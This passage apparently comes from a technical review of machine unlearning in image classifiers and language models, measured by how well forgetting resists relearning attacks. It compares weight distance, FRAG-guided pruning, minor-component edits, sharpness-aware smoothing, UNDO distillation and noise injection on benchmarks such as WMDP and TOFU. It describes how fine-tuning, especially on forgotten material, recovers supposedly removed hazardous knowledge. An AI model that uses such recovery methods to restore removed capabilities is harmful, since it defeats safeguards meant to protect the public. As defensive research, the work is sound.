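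Of all the methods, those that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. After 100 passes and relearning, the Weight Distortion model got 89.6% of ordinary test pictures right, about four points below the model that had barely begun Catastrophic Forgetting, so it made about two-thirds more mistakes.

Weight Distortion also fell short of relearning parity, scoring 58.6% on the forget set, about ten points above the retrained model. The true gap may be larger because Weight Distortion also lowered the model's general accuracy. A model that is worse at recognizing pictures in general should also be worse at recognizing the unusual ones in the forget set, which could hide some of their remaining influence.

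The ranking of the new methods varied across datasets and networks. CBFT resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings from ResNet-18 in ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, forget-set accuracy after relearning on the retain set was 93.4% for SCRUB, 78.9% for Weight Distortion, 73.9% for Weight Dist Reg and 63.5% for the retrained model. The percentages before relearning are consistent with a test on only 77 pictures, so small differences mean little, but the gap between SCRUB and the rest is probably real.

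Applying either Weight Dist Reg or CBFT after unlearning with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers also made the model considerably more resistant. TAR, a method designed to make language models withstand fine-tuning, added no resistance when applied the same way.

### Equal function at a distance

Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately increased the distance, and resistance usually increased too. This is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison of existing methods. However, adding noise also disrupts whatever the weights encoded. To isolate the effect of distance, an experimenter would have to move a model's weights without changing what it computes.

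This is possible in most neural networks. Take a tiny one with two weights:

*f*(*x*) = *a* · relu(*b* · *x*)

A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, can compute *a* · relu(*b* · *x*), where relu, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the network computes relu(*x*). With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, it computes 10 · relu(0.1 · *x*), which equals relu(*x*) for every input. The distance between the two sets of weights is √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9.04, even though the outputs are identical. If the first network were an unlearned model that still contained content that unlearning was meant to remove, the second would contain the same content.

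The example also has a barrier between the two networks. Halfway between them, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, so the output is 5.5 × 0.55 ≈ 3 times as large as it should be. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore be far apart and have a barrier between them, so neither distance nor a barrier can establish that anything has been removed.

Moving the weights this way can even make relearning faster. For a positive input *x*, let *e* be the output minus the correct answer and η the learning rate. One small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the network's slope, *a* · *b*, by:

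change in slope ≈ −η · *e* · *x* · (*a*² + *b*²)

The last factor is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second, so the distant network learns about 50 times as fast, as long as the steps are small enough not to overshoot. Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step for each weight, reduces this advantage to about five times.

Large networks can also have their weights rescaled with little effect on their outputs. ResNets, for example, use batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's outputs, so multiplying the layer's weights by a positive constant barely changes the normalized outputs. An experimenter could therefore rescale a SCRUB model until it was as far from the original as a Weight Distortion model, then run the same relearning test on both. If the rescaled model still recovered nearly everything, distance could not be what protected the Weight Distortion model.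 Siddiqui and colleagues did not run this test.

### Using distance to hide what was deleted

*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses such moves for a different purpose, to protect the privacy of deleted data. An attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model can compare their weights. The difference roughly reveals the training signal from the deleted examples, and the attacker can use it to work out which examples a developer deleted or even to reconstruct them.

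WARP adds extra steps to an existing unlearning method. These steps, called weight teleportation, move the weights while leaving the model's useful predictions almost unchanged. They reduce the following loss:

L(WARP) = Σ over the forget set of ‖gradient of the model's error‖² − β · (distance from the original weights)²

The first term weakens the signal that the deleted examples leave in the weights, and the second, weighted by β, rewards distance from the original weights. In the main version, the steps avoid the directions that each layer uses for the retain set, so predictions on the retain set stay nearly the same, but those on the forget set may change. An alternative version rescales neurons, as in the example above, and preserves every prediction.

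Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six unlearning methods. Their main measure was the chance that an attack ranks a deleted picture above one that the model never trained on, where guessing gives 0.5. For attackers who could see only the model's outputs, WARP lowered this figure from 0.545 to 0.516 for NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference, which removed 64% of the attack's advantage over guessing. For attackers with access to both sets of weights, the best result was a drop from 0.659 to 0.533 for a method called PGU. Maheri and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 92%, but the calculation used for NegGrad+ gives 79%. Some methods gained much less, such as SalUn, whose figure fell only from 0.721 to 0.705.

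They also tried to reconstruct 100 deleted photographs from the change in the weights. The rescaling version of WARP made the reconstructions worse, lowering a standard measure of image quality from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels. An attacker who also searched for the scaling factors did better when the factors varied little, but lost most of this advantage when they varied widely.

None of these experiments measured relearning, and Maheri and colleagues leave to future work whether teleportation could make unlearning harder to reverse. The attacker they consider doesn't need to relearn anything, because the original model still has the forgotten knowledge. The rescaling version can't remove knowledge from an unlearned model, since the model computes the same function afterward. The main version might slow relearning by weakening the gradients on the forget set. But weak gradients could also mean that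 the model still has the knowledge, because gradients are also weak on examples that a model classifies correctly and confidently.

### What distance may stand for

Siddiqui and colleagues did find real resistance to relearning, so distance probably accompanied something else that made relearning harder. One candidate is a partial return to an untrained model. A common rule for setting a network's starting weights gives them a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs to each unit. In ResNet-18's widest layers, *n* is 4,608, which gives 0.021. Weight Distortion's noise is almost exactly that size, so the method comes close to mixing the trained weights with a random start. Training on the retain set then restores what can be learned from that data, much as retraining from scratch would.

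*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* does this mixing explicitly. At each step, its method keeps a share α of the current weights, replaces the rest with new random values, and adjusts the result to preserve performance on the retain set and worsen it on the forget set. If α were 0.99, the original weights' direct contribution would fall to about 37% after 100 steps. The distance grows here too, but as a byproduct of replacing old weights.

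The apparent effect of distance may also reflect the limits of the relearning test. Siddiqui and colleagues' ten passes over the retain set amount to about 3,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If they used Adam for relearning, as they did for the original training, each step would move a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The whole run could then move a weight by at most about 0.04, and in practice by much less, because successive steps partly cancel out. Weight Distortion typically shifts each weight by 0.02, so the test could hardly have brought most of them back. They found that the most resistant models' scores barely changed during relearning, which counts against this explanation. A longer run with a higher learning rate would be a better check.

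However, relearning may not need to cover the whole distance. Cheng and Amiri tested models along the straight line between the weights of original and unlearned language models, using MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. For much of the way, these models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only past a certain point. A small move back could restore the content in a model only slightly past that point, so the distance past it may matter more than the total distance.

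The models first stopped reproducing the text word for word, and only later lost the ability to answer questions about it. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later. But they measured both changes from the models' outputs and did not run relearning tests at points along the line, so the later stage could be a more thorough form of suppression.

Another possibility is that distant models solve the same task in a different way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* studied classifiers that relied on a misleading cue in their training pictures. After fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the models ignored the cue, and a barrier separated them from the originals. Fine-tuning at a low or moderate learning rate produced no barrier on pictures containing the cue. By analogy, a barrier after unlearning could mean that the model no longer uses whatever supported the forgotten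 examples.

Cheng and Amiri applied this idea to unlearned and retrained language models. On TOFU, every method except NPO produced models with no smooth straight-line connection to the retrained model on measures of forgetting, even when the two were about equally useful. They conclude that the other methods work differently from retraining. In a separate test on WMDP's computer security questions, however, NPO's forgetting deteriorated quickly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The two tests used different data, but together they suggest that a model can be connected to the retrained one without sharing its resistance to relearning.

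Another result suggests that a model can become more resistant to relearning without moving farther from its original weights. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two NPO models and three points on a path between them. The averaged model resisted relearning on Wikipedia text much better than ordinary NPO models. If the path was straight, the average can't have been farther from the original than the more distant of the two NPO models. Cheng and Amiri attribute the improvement to a flatter loss, meaning that small changes to the weights affect the model's performance less.

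Distance also treats all weights alike, so a change to weights that served only the forgotten content counts as much as an equally large change to weights that the whole network needs. This may explain why Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) that distance predicts recovery only weakly in language models.

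## Which weights are changed

Chen and colleagues use which weights an unlearning method changes, rather than how far it moves them, to predict how well the unlearning will resist relearning. They argue that an edit will last if it changes weights that matter a lot for the forget set and very little for the retain set. They measure this with a score called the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), which takes 25 seconds to calculate for a model with 1 billion parameters. The shortest relearning run they report takes about half an hour.

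### Scoring an edit

Most weights in a language model connect one input of a layer to one output. The weight *W*ᵢⱼ multiplies input *j* and adds the result to output *i*. Chen and colleagues run 128 short passages from each set through the original model and record the average strength of every input, *f*ⱼ on the forget set and *r*ⱼ on the retain set. Each weight then gets two importance scores:

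*F*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · *f*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ

*R*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · *r*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ

If *D* is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, then:

FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap. It doesn't depend on size, so multiplying every change by ten leaves FRAG the same.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1. The first weight's input has a strength of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second weight's input has a strength of 1 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set. *F* is then (4, 0.25) and *R* is (0.25, 4).

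| Change | Weight distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| First weight by 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Second weight by 1 | 1 | −0.94 |
| Both weights by 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Both weights by 10 | 14 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues tried something close to the last row on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They added random noise to many of its weights, which moved it a distance of 404. Its accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and then to 53.5% after training on the retain set. The model had forgotten almost nothing, but it would look highly resistant if judged only by distance and recovery. Its FRAG was 0.004, compared with 0.092 for a model they had pruned with their own method. The second cosine is essential here, because the first was higher for the noised model (0.38) than for the pruned one (0.22).

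### Why an edit might survive

The case for FRAG rests on how training updates a weight. If *y*ᵢ is the output that *W*ᵢⱼ feeds into and L is the loss, the gradient is:

∂L/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂*y*ᵢ) · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the value of the weight's input on the current training example. If that input is zero on all the relearning data, the weight's gradient is always zero and training never restores the weight. A developer who set such a weight to zero could expect it to stay at zero.

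Few inputs are exactly zero, and Chen and colleagues say that nearly every weight matters somewhat to both sets. Under plain gradient descent, a weight with a weak input still gets only a small update. But their relearning tests used AdamW, a version of Adam, which reduces this protection by enlarging the steps of weights whose gradients are consistently small. Even if some weights are protected, the content could return through others that do receive updates.

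The protection weakens further when the relearning data include forgotten content, because that content reactivates the silent inputs. The weights on those inputs then receive gradients that push toward restoring what the developer removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested each model with the forget set.

The measure of recovery was extraction strength. A tester gives the model more and more of an answer until it completes the rest correctly, and the score is the share of the answer that the tester did not have to supply. In one case, RMU had made a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters forget a tenth of TOFU. The model's extraction strength rose from 0.034 to only 0.058 after training on the retain set, but to 0.810 after training on both sets. A developer who had tested only with the retain set would have thought the unlearning was secure.

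### How well the score predicts recovery

Chen and colleagues compared FRAG with distance on 30 unlearned models, made with five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama 3.2. They left out models that unlearning had wrecked. They trained each of the 30 for one pass over both sets and measured the rise in extraction strength. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and that rise. A value of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always regained less.

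| Models | FRAG | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.78 | −0.36 |
| 24, without the pruning method of Chen and colleagues | −0.74 | −0.10 |
| 12 of those 24, with 1 billion parameters | −0.85 | −0.36 |
| 12 of those 24, with 3 billion parameters | −0.71 | +0.13 |

Chen and colleagues designed their own method to score well on FRAG, so leaving it out is an important check. But the remaining 24 models are not very varied. Eighteen came from gradient difference, NPO and RMU, which are dense methods, meaning they make small changes throughout large parts of the network. The other six came from Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole units. The pruned models all scored at least 0.002 on FRAG, while no dense model scored above 0.0002. FRAG therefore mostly separates pruning from fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues concede that it ranks dense methods only coarsely.

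The model-by-model results suggest that FRAG may even rank RMU and NPO in the wrong order. For every combination of model and forget-set size, RMU's rounded FRAG score was at least as high as NPO's, yet the RMU model regained far more. Recalculating the correlations from these results across the 24 models reproduces the −0.10 for distance but gives no stronger than −0.38 for FRAG, even when every tie caused by rounding is resolved in FRAG's favor. That is still stronger than the correlation for distance, but the published scores don't support one as strong as −0.74.

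Barriers between the original and unlearned models, which Siddiqui and colleagues also studied, predicted nothing. Only Selective Pruning produced a barrier, and none of the 42 models made by the dense methods or by Chen and colleagues' own method had one.

### Pruning what the forget set needs

Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into an unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). It scores the weights that feed into each output:

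*S*ᵢⱼ = rank(*F*ᵢⱼ) − β · rank(*R*ᵢⱼ) + λ · rank(|*W*ᵢⱼ|)

The first term raises the scores of weights that matter for the forget set, and the second, controlled by β, lowers the scores of those that matter for the retain set. The third raises the scores of large weights, because removing small ones would change little. FRP then sets the top-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of those in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

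The next table follows the smaller Llama model after it had forgotten a tenth of TOFU. It gives extraction strength after further training on both the forget set and the retain set:

| Passes of relearning | Retrained model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
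| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

FRP slowed relearning but did not prevent it. The training data contained the answers, so even the retrained model learned some of them, but after ten passes the FRP model's score was twice the retrained model's. FRP's advantage over NPO was modest throughout. The results also depended heavily on the training procedure. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, hardly any content returned in any of the models, so a tester who used only that procedure would have concluded that all the methods worked.

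Two comparisons support the claim that it matters which weights are changed. At nearly the same weight distance, about 120, extraction strength rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning and by 0.049 after FRP. However, the FRP model scored lower on a combined measure of general performance, at 0.366 compared with 0.499 for the Selective Pruning model. The second comparison matched FRP and RMU models on this measure, and the FRP models regained between about a fifth and half as much as the RMU models.

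FRP's main drawback is lost general ability. On Qwen2.5-14B, with no protection for the retain set (β = 0), it lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, from 0.788 to 0.668. Accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 0.583 to 0.429. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model kept more than half of its original advantage over chance. Training on the retain set then raised MMLU to 0.707 without restoring the security knowledge. RMU lowered MMLU by less than a point, but the same training raised the RMU model's security score from 0.479 to 0.552. Chen and colleagues did not report relearning with security material on this model, the case where, by their own argument, protection should be weakest.

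### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues also try to put edits where relearning is unlikely to undo them, but they work with directions in a model's internal activity instead of individual weights. These directions fall into two groups: the dominant components, which are the few along which activity on the forget set varies most, and the minor components, which are the many others.

Relearning undoes edits along the dominant components faster partly because activity varies more along them. Xiao and colleagues also argue that these components tend to represent features that different texts share, such as topic and sentence structure. Many relearning examples therefore push the model the same way along them, and the effects add up even if none of the examples contains the forgotten fact. Minor components tend to represent what is particular to one text, so different examples push the model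 in different ways along them and the effects largely cancel out.

Like the gradient argument, this one depends on what the relearning data contain. Training repeatedly on the forgotten text itself would push the weights the same way each time, even along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues' main tests don't cover this case, because they reuse Deeb and Roger's test, which trains on some forgotten facts and measures recovery of others.

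Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant part of the internal activity *h* before calculating the unlearning loss:

*P*(*h*) = *h* − Σₖ ⟨*h*, *v*ₖ⟩ · *v*ₖ, with *k* running from 0 to *K* − 1

The vector *v*₀ is the direction of the average activity, the other *v*ₖ are the top components, and ⟨*h*, *v*ₖ⟩ is the amount of *h* that lies along *v*ₖ. The unlearning loss is meant to act mainly on the minor components.

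Adding this step to RMU alone lowered accuracy on the computer security questions after relearning by less than a point. The step worked better alongside CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique that removes common directions from the weight updates. With a different unlearning loss, MLP Breaking, which makes the activity of parts of the network unlike the original, CIR alone cut accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding the new step lowered it to 31.6%.

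Those models had not all forgotten equally well before relearning, so Xiao and colleagues also compared models at nearly the same starting accuracy. Both methods in this comparison used MLP Breaking and CIR:

| WMDP questions | Minor-component step | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | No | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Computer security | Yes | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | No | 23.2% | 29.6% |
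| Biology | Yes | 22.8% | 25.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, so little of the biology knowledge seems to have returned. But the evidence is weak, because the held-out fifth of each set contained only about 40 security questions and 30 biology questions. The gaps therefore amount to roughly three security questions and one biology question. The models with the minor-component step also went through more unlearning, with 208 steps instead of 96 for security and 231 instead of 154 for biology. In image generators, longer unlearning alone made some methods considerably more resistant.

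A control experiment better supports the role of dominant components. Instead of removing the top 32 directions before calculating the loss, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 from the middle of the ranking or 32 at random. Accuracy on the security questions after relearning was then 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, close to the 37.2% for CIR alone. MMLU scores differed by only half a point. However, the choice of *K* can matter. On biology, removing two directions left accuracy after relearning at 36.7%, worse than skipping the step. Xiao and colleagues chose *K* partly by how well the model resisted relearning, so their results may look somewhat better than a developer should expect on new data.

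### Flattening the loss surface

A third approach tries to make forgetting hold not only at the unlearned model's exact weights but also at nearby ones. If the unlearning loss is low at one point and rises steeply around it, a short step can undo the forgetting. If the surrounding region is flat, the same step should change less. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore minimize the worst loss within a small radius ρ of the current weights θ:

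minimize over θ: max L(forget, at θ + δ) + λ · L(retain, at θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

L(forget) here is an unlearning loss such as NPO's, δ is a small change to the weights, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The maximum stands in for someone trying to reverse the unlearning. Solving for it exactly would be too expensive, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. To a first approximation:

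max L(forget, at θ + δ) ≈ L(forget, at θ) + ρ · ‖gradient of L(forget)‖

The method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), thus penalizes a steep slope. Fan and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight language model, and then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over a few examples from the forget set. These are the models' accuracies on WMDP's biology questions:

| Method | Unlearned | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
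|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

SAM clearly slowed recovery, but it lowered the MMLU score from 44% to 42%. Four other ways of smoothing the loss, including adding random noise and averaging weights from different stages of training, also slowed recovery, though generally by less. Smoothing could also explain why Cheng and Amiri found the averaged NPO model more resistant.

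However, the protected radius is tiny. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 because 0.1 interfered with unlearning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the first step of Adam can move 7 billion weights a total distance of about 0.00001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.84, more than 80 times that radius. Any resistance beyond the first step must therefore come from flatness that happens to extend much farther than the method requires. *SAUL* (2026), which smooths both the forgetting and the retaining loss, cautions that robustness to small weight changes alone does not imply resistance to recovery attacks.

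Later tests of SAM had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues combined it with several unlearning losses on Llama 3.1 8B. It gave no protection when added to NPO, with accuracy on the security questions after relearning at 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it. But adding SAM to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 28.5%, better than the 31.6% from Xiao and colleagues' own method. On biology, the same combination did slightly worse than CIR without SAM. One likely reason the NPO result differs from Fan and colleagues' result is that the relearning test was longer. Fan and colleagues used at most a few passes over a few dozen examples, while Xiao and colleagues used 100 passes over most of the forget set. A method that only delays recovery would do well in the shorter test but fail the longer one.

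Smoothing may also be better at preventing a model from relearning exact wording than from relearning knowledge. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) smoothed both the weights and the internal activity of a model that was forgetting the Harry Potter books. After 100 steps of relearning, the model scored 6.8 for reproducing passages word for word, compared with 20.6 for NPO and 15.6 for NPO with SAM. It scored 33.0 for answering questions about the books, compared with 34.1 for NPO and 35.4 for NPO with SAM, so nearly as much of the knowledge had returned. They also found that long runs of NPO with SAM destroyed the model's usefulness.

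Flatness may matter less than how separately a model represents different examples. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers, classifiers trained to have a flat loss, and "grokked" classifiers, which were trained long after they had fit their data, until they suddenly generalized well. Flatness made unlearning more stable, but the grokked models did better still, apparently because their representations of different examples were more separate. The comparison measured how well the models unlearned, but not how well they resisted relearning.

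In one case, smoothing seems to have made relearning easier. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, wanted to stop unlearned models from failing on harmless questions that mention a forgotten topic, such as SARS-CoV-2. During unlearning, they added random noise to the internal activity the model was supposed to preserve on the retain set. This helped with the harmless questions, but when they fine-tuned the models on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the smoothed models appeared to relearn faster than the ordinary unlearned models.

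Dang and colleagues suggest that a smoother loss gives training a clearer signal, so the model needs fewer examples. They base this on theoretical work about simpler models and did not test it directly. Their method smooths the model's behavior on the retain set, whereas SAM smooths the unlearning loss, so the two results are compatible. A flat region around the forget set may slow the first steps of relearning, while a generally smoother model may be easier to teach anything, including what it was supposed to forget.

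## Rebuilding the model on fresh or noised weights

The methods described so far mostly edit the original model's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead discard the weights or heavily damage them, then restore the useful abilities by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Small language models treated this way resisted relearning almost as well as a retrained model, but the method used much of the computation that retraining would have needed.

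### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues first tested how much an unlearning method would achieve if it made a model's outputs match a retrained model's almost exactly. They trained small language models from scratch to have a real retrained model to match. In one setting, the original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, while the retrained model was trained only on English. In the other, the models had 300 million parameters, and the original was trained on all four arithmetic operations, while the retrained model was trained only on addition and subtraction.

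The retrained model then served as the teacher for two students. One started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, which for each next token is:

KL = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) · log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the student's. The sum is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every token. The training text included the forget set, so the students also learned to predict Korean as badly as the teacher did. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students.

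Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens in the Korean test). They tried ten learning rates and took the highest recovery at each point. The student that started from random weights relearned the missing content about as fast as the retrained model, while the student that started from the original weights relearned it much faster.

A tester who compared outputs would have approved both students, even with a retrained model at hand. Siddiqui and colleagues' simple membership inference test had missed a similar problem, but that test looked at much less than the full set of probabilities. One small step of gradient descent shows how two models can agree in their outputs and still relearn at different speeds. If *y* gives the correct next token a probability of 1 and every other token 0, the step changes the scores behind the student's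 probabilities by:

change in scores ≈ −η · *J* · *J*ᵀ · (*q* − *y*)

η is the learning rate, and *J* lists how strongly each score responds to each weight. Two students with the same outputs have the same error, *q* − *y*, but *J* depends on their weights and can be very different. Presumably the first student still had most of what it needed to write Korean, so small changes were enough to bring Korean back.

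The starting weights are the more likely cause, because neither student's outputs matched perfectly. Slight differences in the first student's outputs could still have revealed the leftover Korean.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who already had a retrained model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the ideal teacher with an unlearned model. They made it with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. They then distilled the unlearned model into a student of the same size that started from random weights.

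In both settings, the students resisted relearning better than their teachers for all three methods, and some came close to the retrained model. RMU had the weakest result, on arithmetic. Its teacher got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student benefits less when its teacher balances forgetting and keeping poorly.

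A teacher can also pass on content that it seems to have forgotten. In an online post about *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the team describes making a model forget how to tell stories involving trees and then distilling it. The student was still vulnerable to relearning. In the comments, a team member explains how content can leak even through harmless text. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centers in two cities, one of them secret. When a sentence is about to name the other city, the teacher still gives the secret one a high probability, and the student learns from that probability. Removing every document about the secret site from the distillation data would not prevent this. The teacher would also have to stop giving the secret city a high probability in ordinary sentences.

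### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Distillation from random weights took as many steps as the original training. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It first unlearns, then makes a damaged copy of the unlearned model, and finally trains the copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damaged weights are:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · *N*

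*N* is a set of random weights drawn by a standard network initialization rule. The mixing coefficient α sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. The copy is identical to the unlearned model when α is 0, and it is a new random network when α and β are both 1.

Most runs used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, each damaged weight is 0.4 times the old weight plus 0.06 times a random one, so the method shrinks the weights more than it adds noise. Changing β usually made little difference, and the test on hazardous knowledge used no noise.

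Without noise, shrinking the weights removes nothing, because anyone could divide them by 1 − α and get the unlearned model back exactly. Any resistance to relearning must therefore come from the distillation that follows. A likely explanation is that repairing the useful abilities also overwrites whatever remained of the forgotten ones.

Distillation continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it had gone through the whole training corpus once. Lee and colleagues then measured robustness as:

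robustness = (*P*(UNDO) − *P*(unlearned)) / (*P*(retrained) − *P*(unlearned))

*P* is a model's performance on the forget set after relearning. A score of 0 means UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means it matched retraining. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with the number of training steps. According to the discussion of the team's post, reaching half of the possible robustness took about 30% of the steps needed to retrain.

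Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched a retrained model with 60% to 80% of the compute. However, they measured compute in training steps, and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. By a common rule of thumb, a teacher of the same size adds about a third, so 60% to 80% of the steps would take about 80% to 107% of the computation, unless the developer could reuse stored teacher outputs. The strongest setting may therefore save little or no computation compared with retraining.

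UNDO also requires less labeling than retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, because the unlearning step uses a few examples and the distillation step uses unlabeled text. To retrain, the developer has to decide which documents in the entire corpus to leave out. But the developer can label a small sample and train a classifier to sort the rest, so UNDO saves less labeling work in practice than the difference between 0.01% and the entire corpus.

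UNDO clearly did better than other methods in the two small settings. With α at 0.6, it kept more of its resistance after 500 steps of relearning than SAM, RepNoise (which adds noise to a model's internal activity) or UnDIAL (which uses distillation without damaging the weights first).

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP's biology and computer security questions. They had neither the original training corpus nor the computing power to repair heavy damage. The model had learned from 2 trillion tokens, and they distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% of that number. This table shows its accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, after distillation:

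| α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the setting that worked well in the small models left this one with no measurable general knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore used α = 0.25. They tried to retrain the unlearned knowledge into each model with seven combinations of data and training procedure, and judged the model by the most successful attempt. UNDO made models unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU more resistant to relearning on both sets of questions, but lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 4.88%. Considering both resistance and accuracy, UNDO did about as well as SAM and RepNoise.

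Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which is plausible. Repairing the small language model after noising at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original training corpus. If Gemma needed the same share, it would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. Nobody has tested whether UNDO would match a retrained Gemma with that much distillation, so the evidence that it can equal retraining comes only from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters.

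### Adding noise at every step

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, from April 2026, also mixes random weights into a model but does so throughout unlearning. Its measure of success, relearning convergence delay, is the area under the relearning curve:

delay = ∫ (error after *t* steps of relearning − lowest error relearning can reach) d*t*

In practice, the delay is the sum of the error over a limited number of steps. It is large for a model that relearns slowly, but also for one that starts with a very high error, even if that error then falls quickly, so the measure partly rewards suppression.

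The update at each step of unlearning is:

θₜ = α · θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · *N* − η · *g*(retain) + *c* · η · *g*(forget)

Here α is the share of the old weights that the method keeps, so a higher α means less damage, whereas in UNDO it means more. Multiplying the weights by α is a form of weight decay. The *g* terms are the gradients on the two sets, and *c* sets the strength of the gradient ascent.

The paper also claims exponential convergence, but this concerns performance on the retain set. In simplified form, its bound is:

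excess error on the retain set after *t* steps ≤ *A* · e^(−*kt*) + *B*

*A*, *k* and *B* are positive constants. Only the first term shrinks as unlearning continues, so *B* remains, and it is larger with more noise or stronger gradient ascent. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and curves upward in every direction. It also assumes limits on the slopes and on the distances between successive weights. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof doesn't apply directly to the models in the experiments.

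The paper proves an upper limit on how long relearning can be delayed, assuming ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss. A developer who wants to guarantee resistance to relearning needs a lower limit, and the only one the paper gives is zero.

The experiments had mixed results. In one test, an image classifier had to forget a random 30% of its training pictures. After unlearning with noise, its accuracy and privacy scores differed from those of a retrained model by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Classifiers unlearned with noise also generally took a long time to relearn the forgotten data.

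In Stable Diffusion, noise had the opposite effect on relearning. Adding it to ESD reduced the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but also shortened the relearning delay from 538 to 524. Adding both noise and gradient ascent to SalUn shortened the delay from 530 to 507. The differences are small, but in both cases the model that produced less nudity relearned it slightly faster. The paper attributes this to the use of Adam instead of ordinary gradient descent. This is a serious limitation because people commonly fine-tune image generators with versions of Adam.

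### Leaving the content out from the start

Developers can filter a model's data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their fuller filter searched for suspicious terms and passed documents containing them to a classifier, using less than 1% as much computation as training. A simpler version, which removed every document with at least two listed terms, discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

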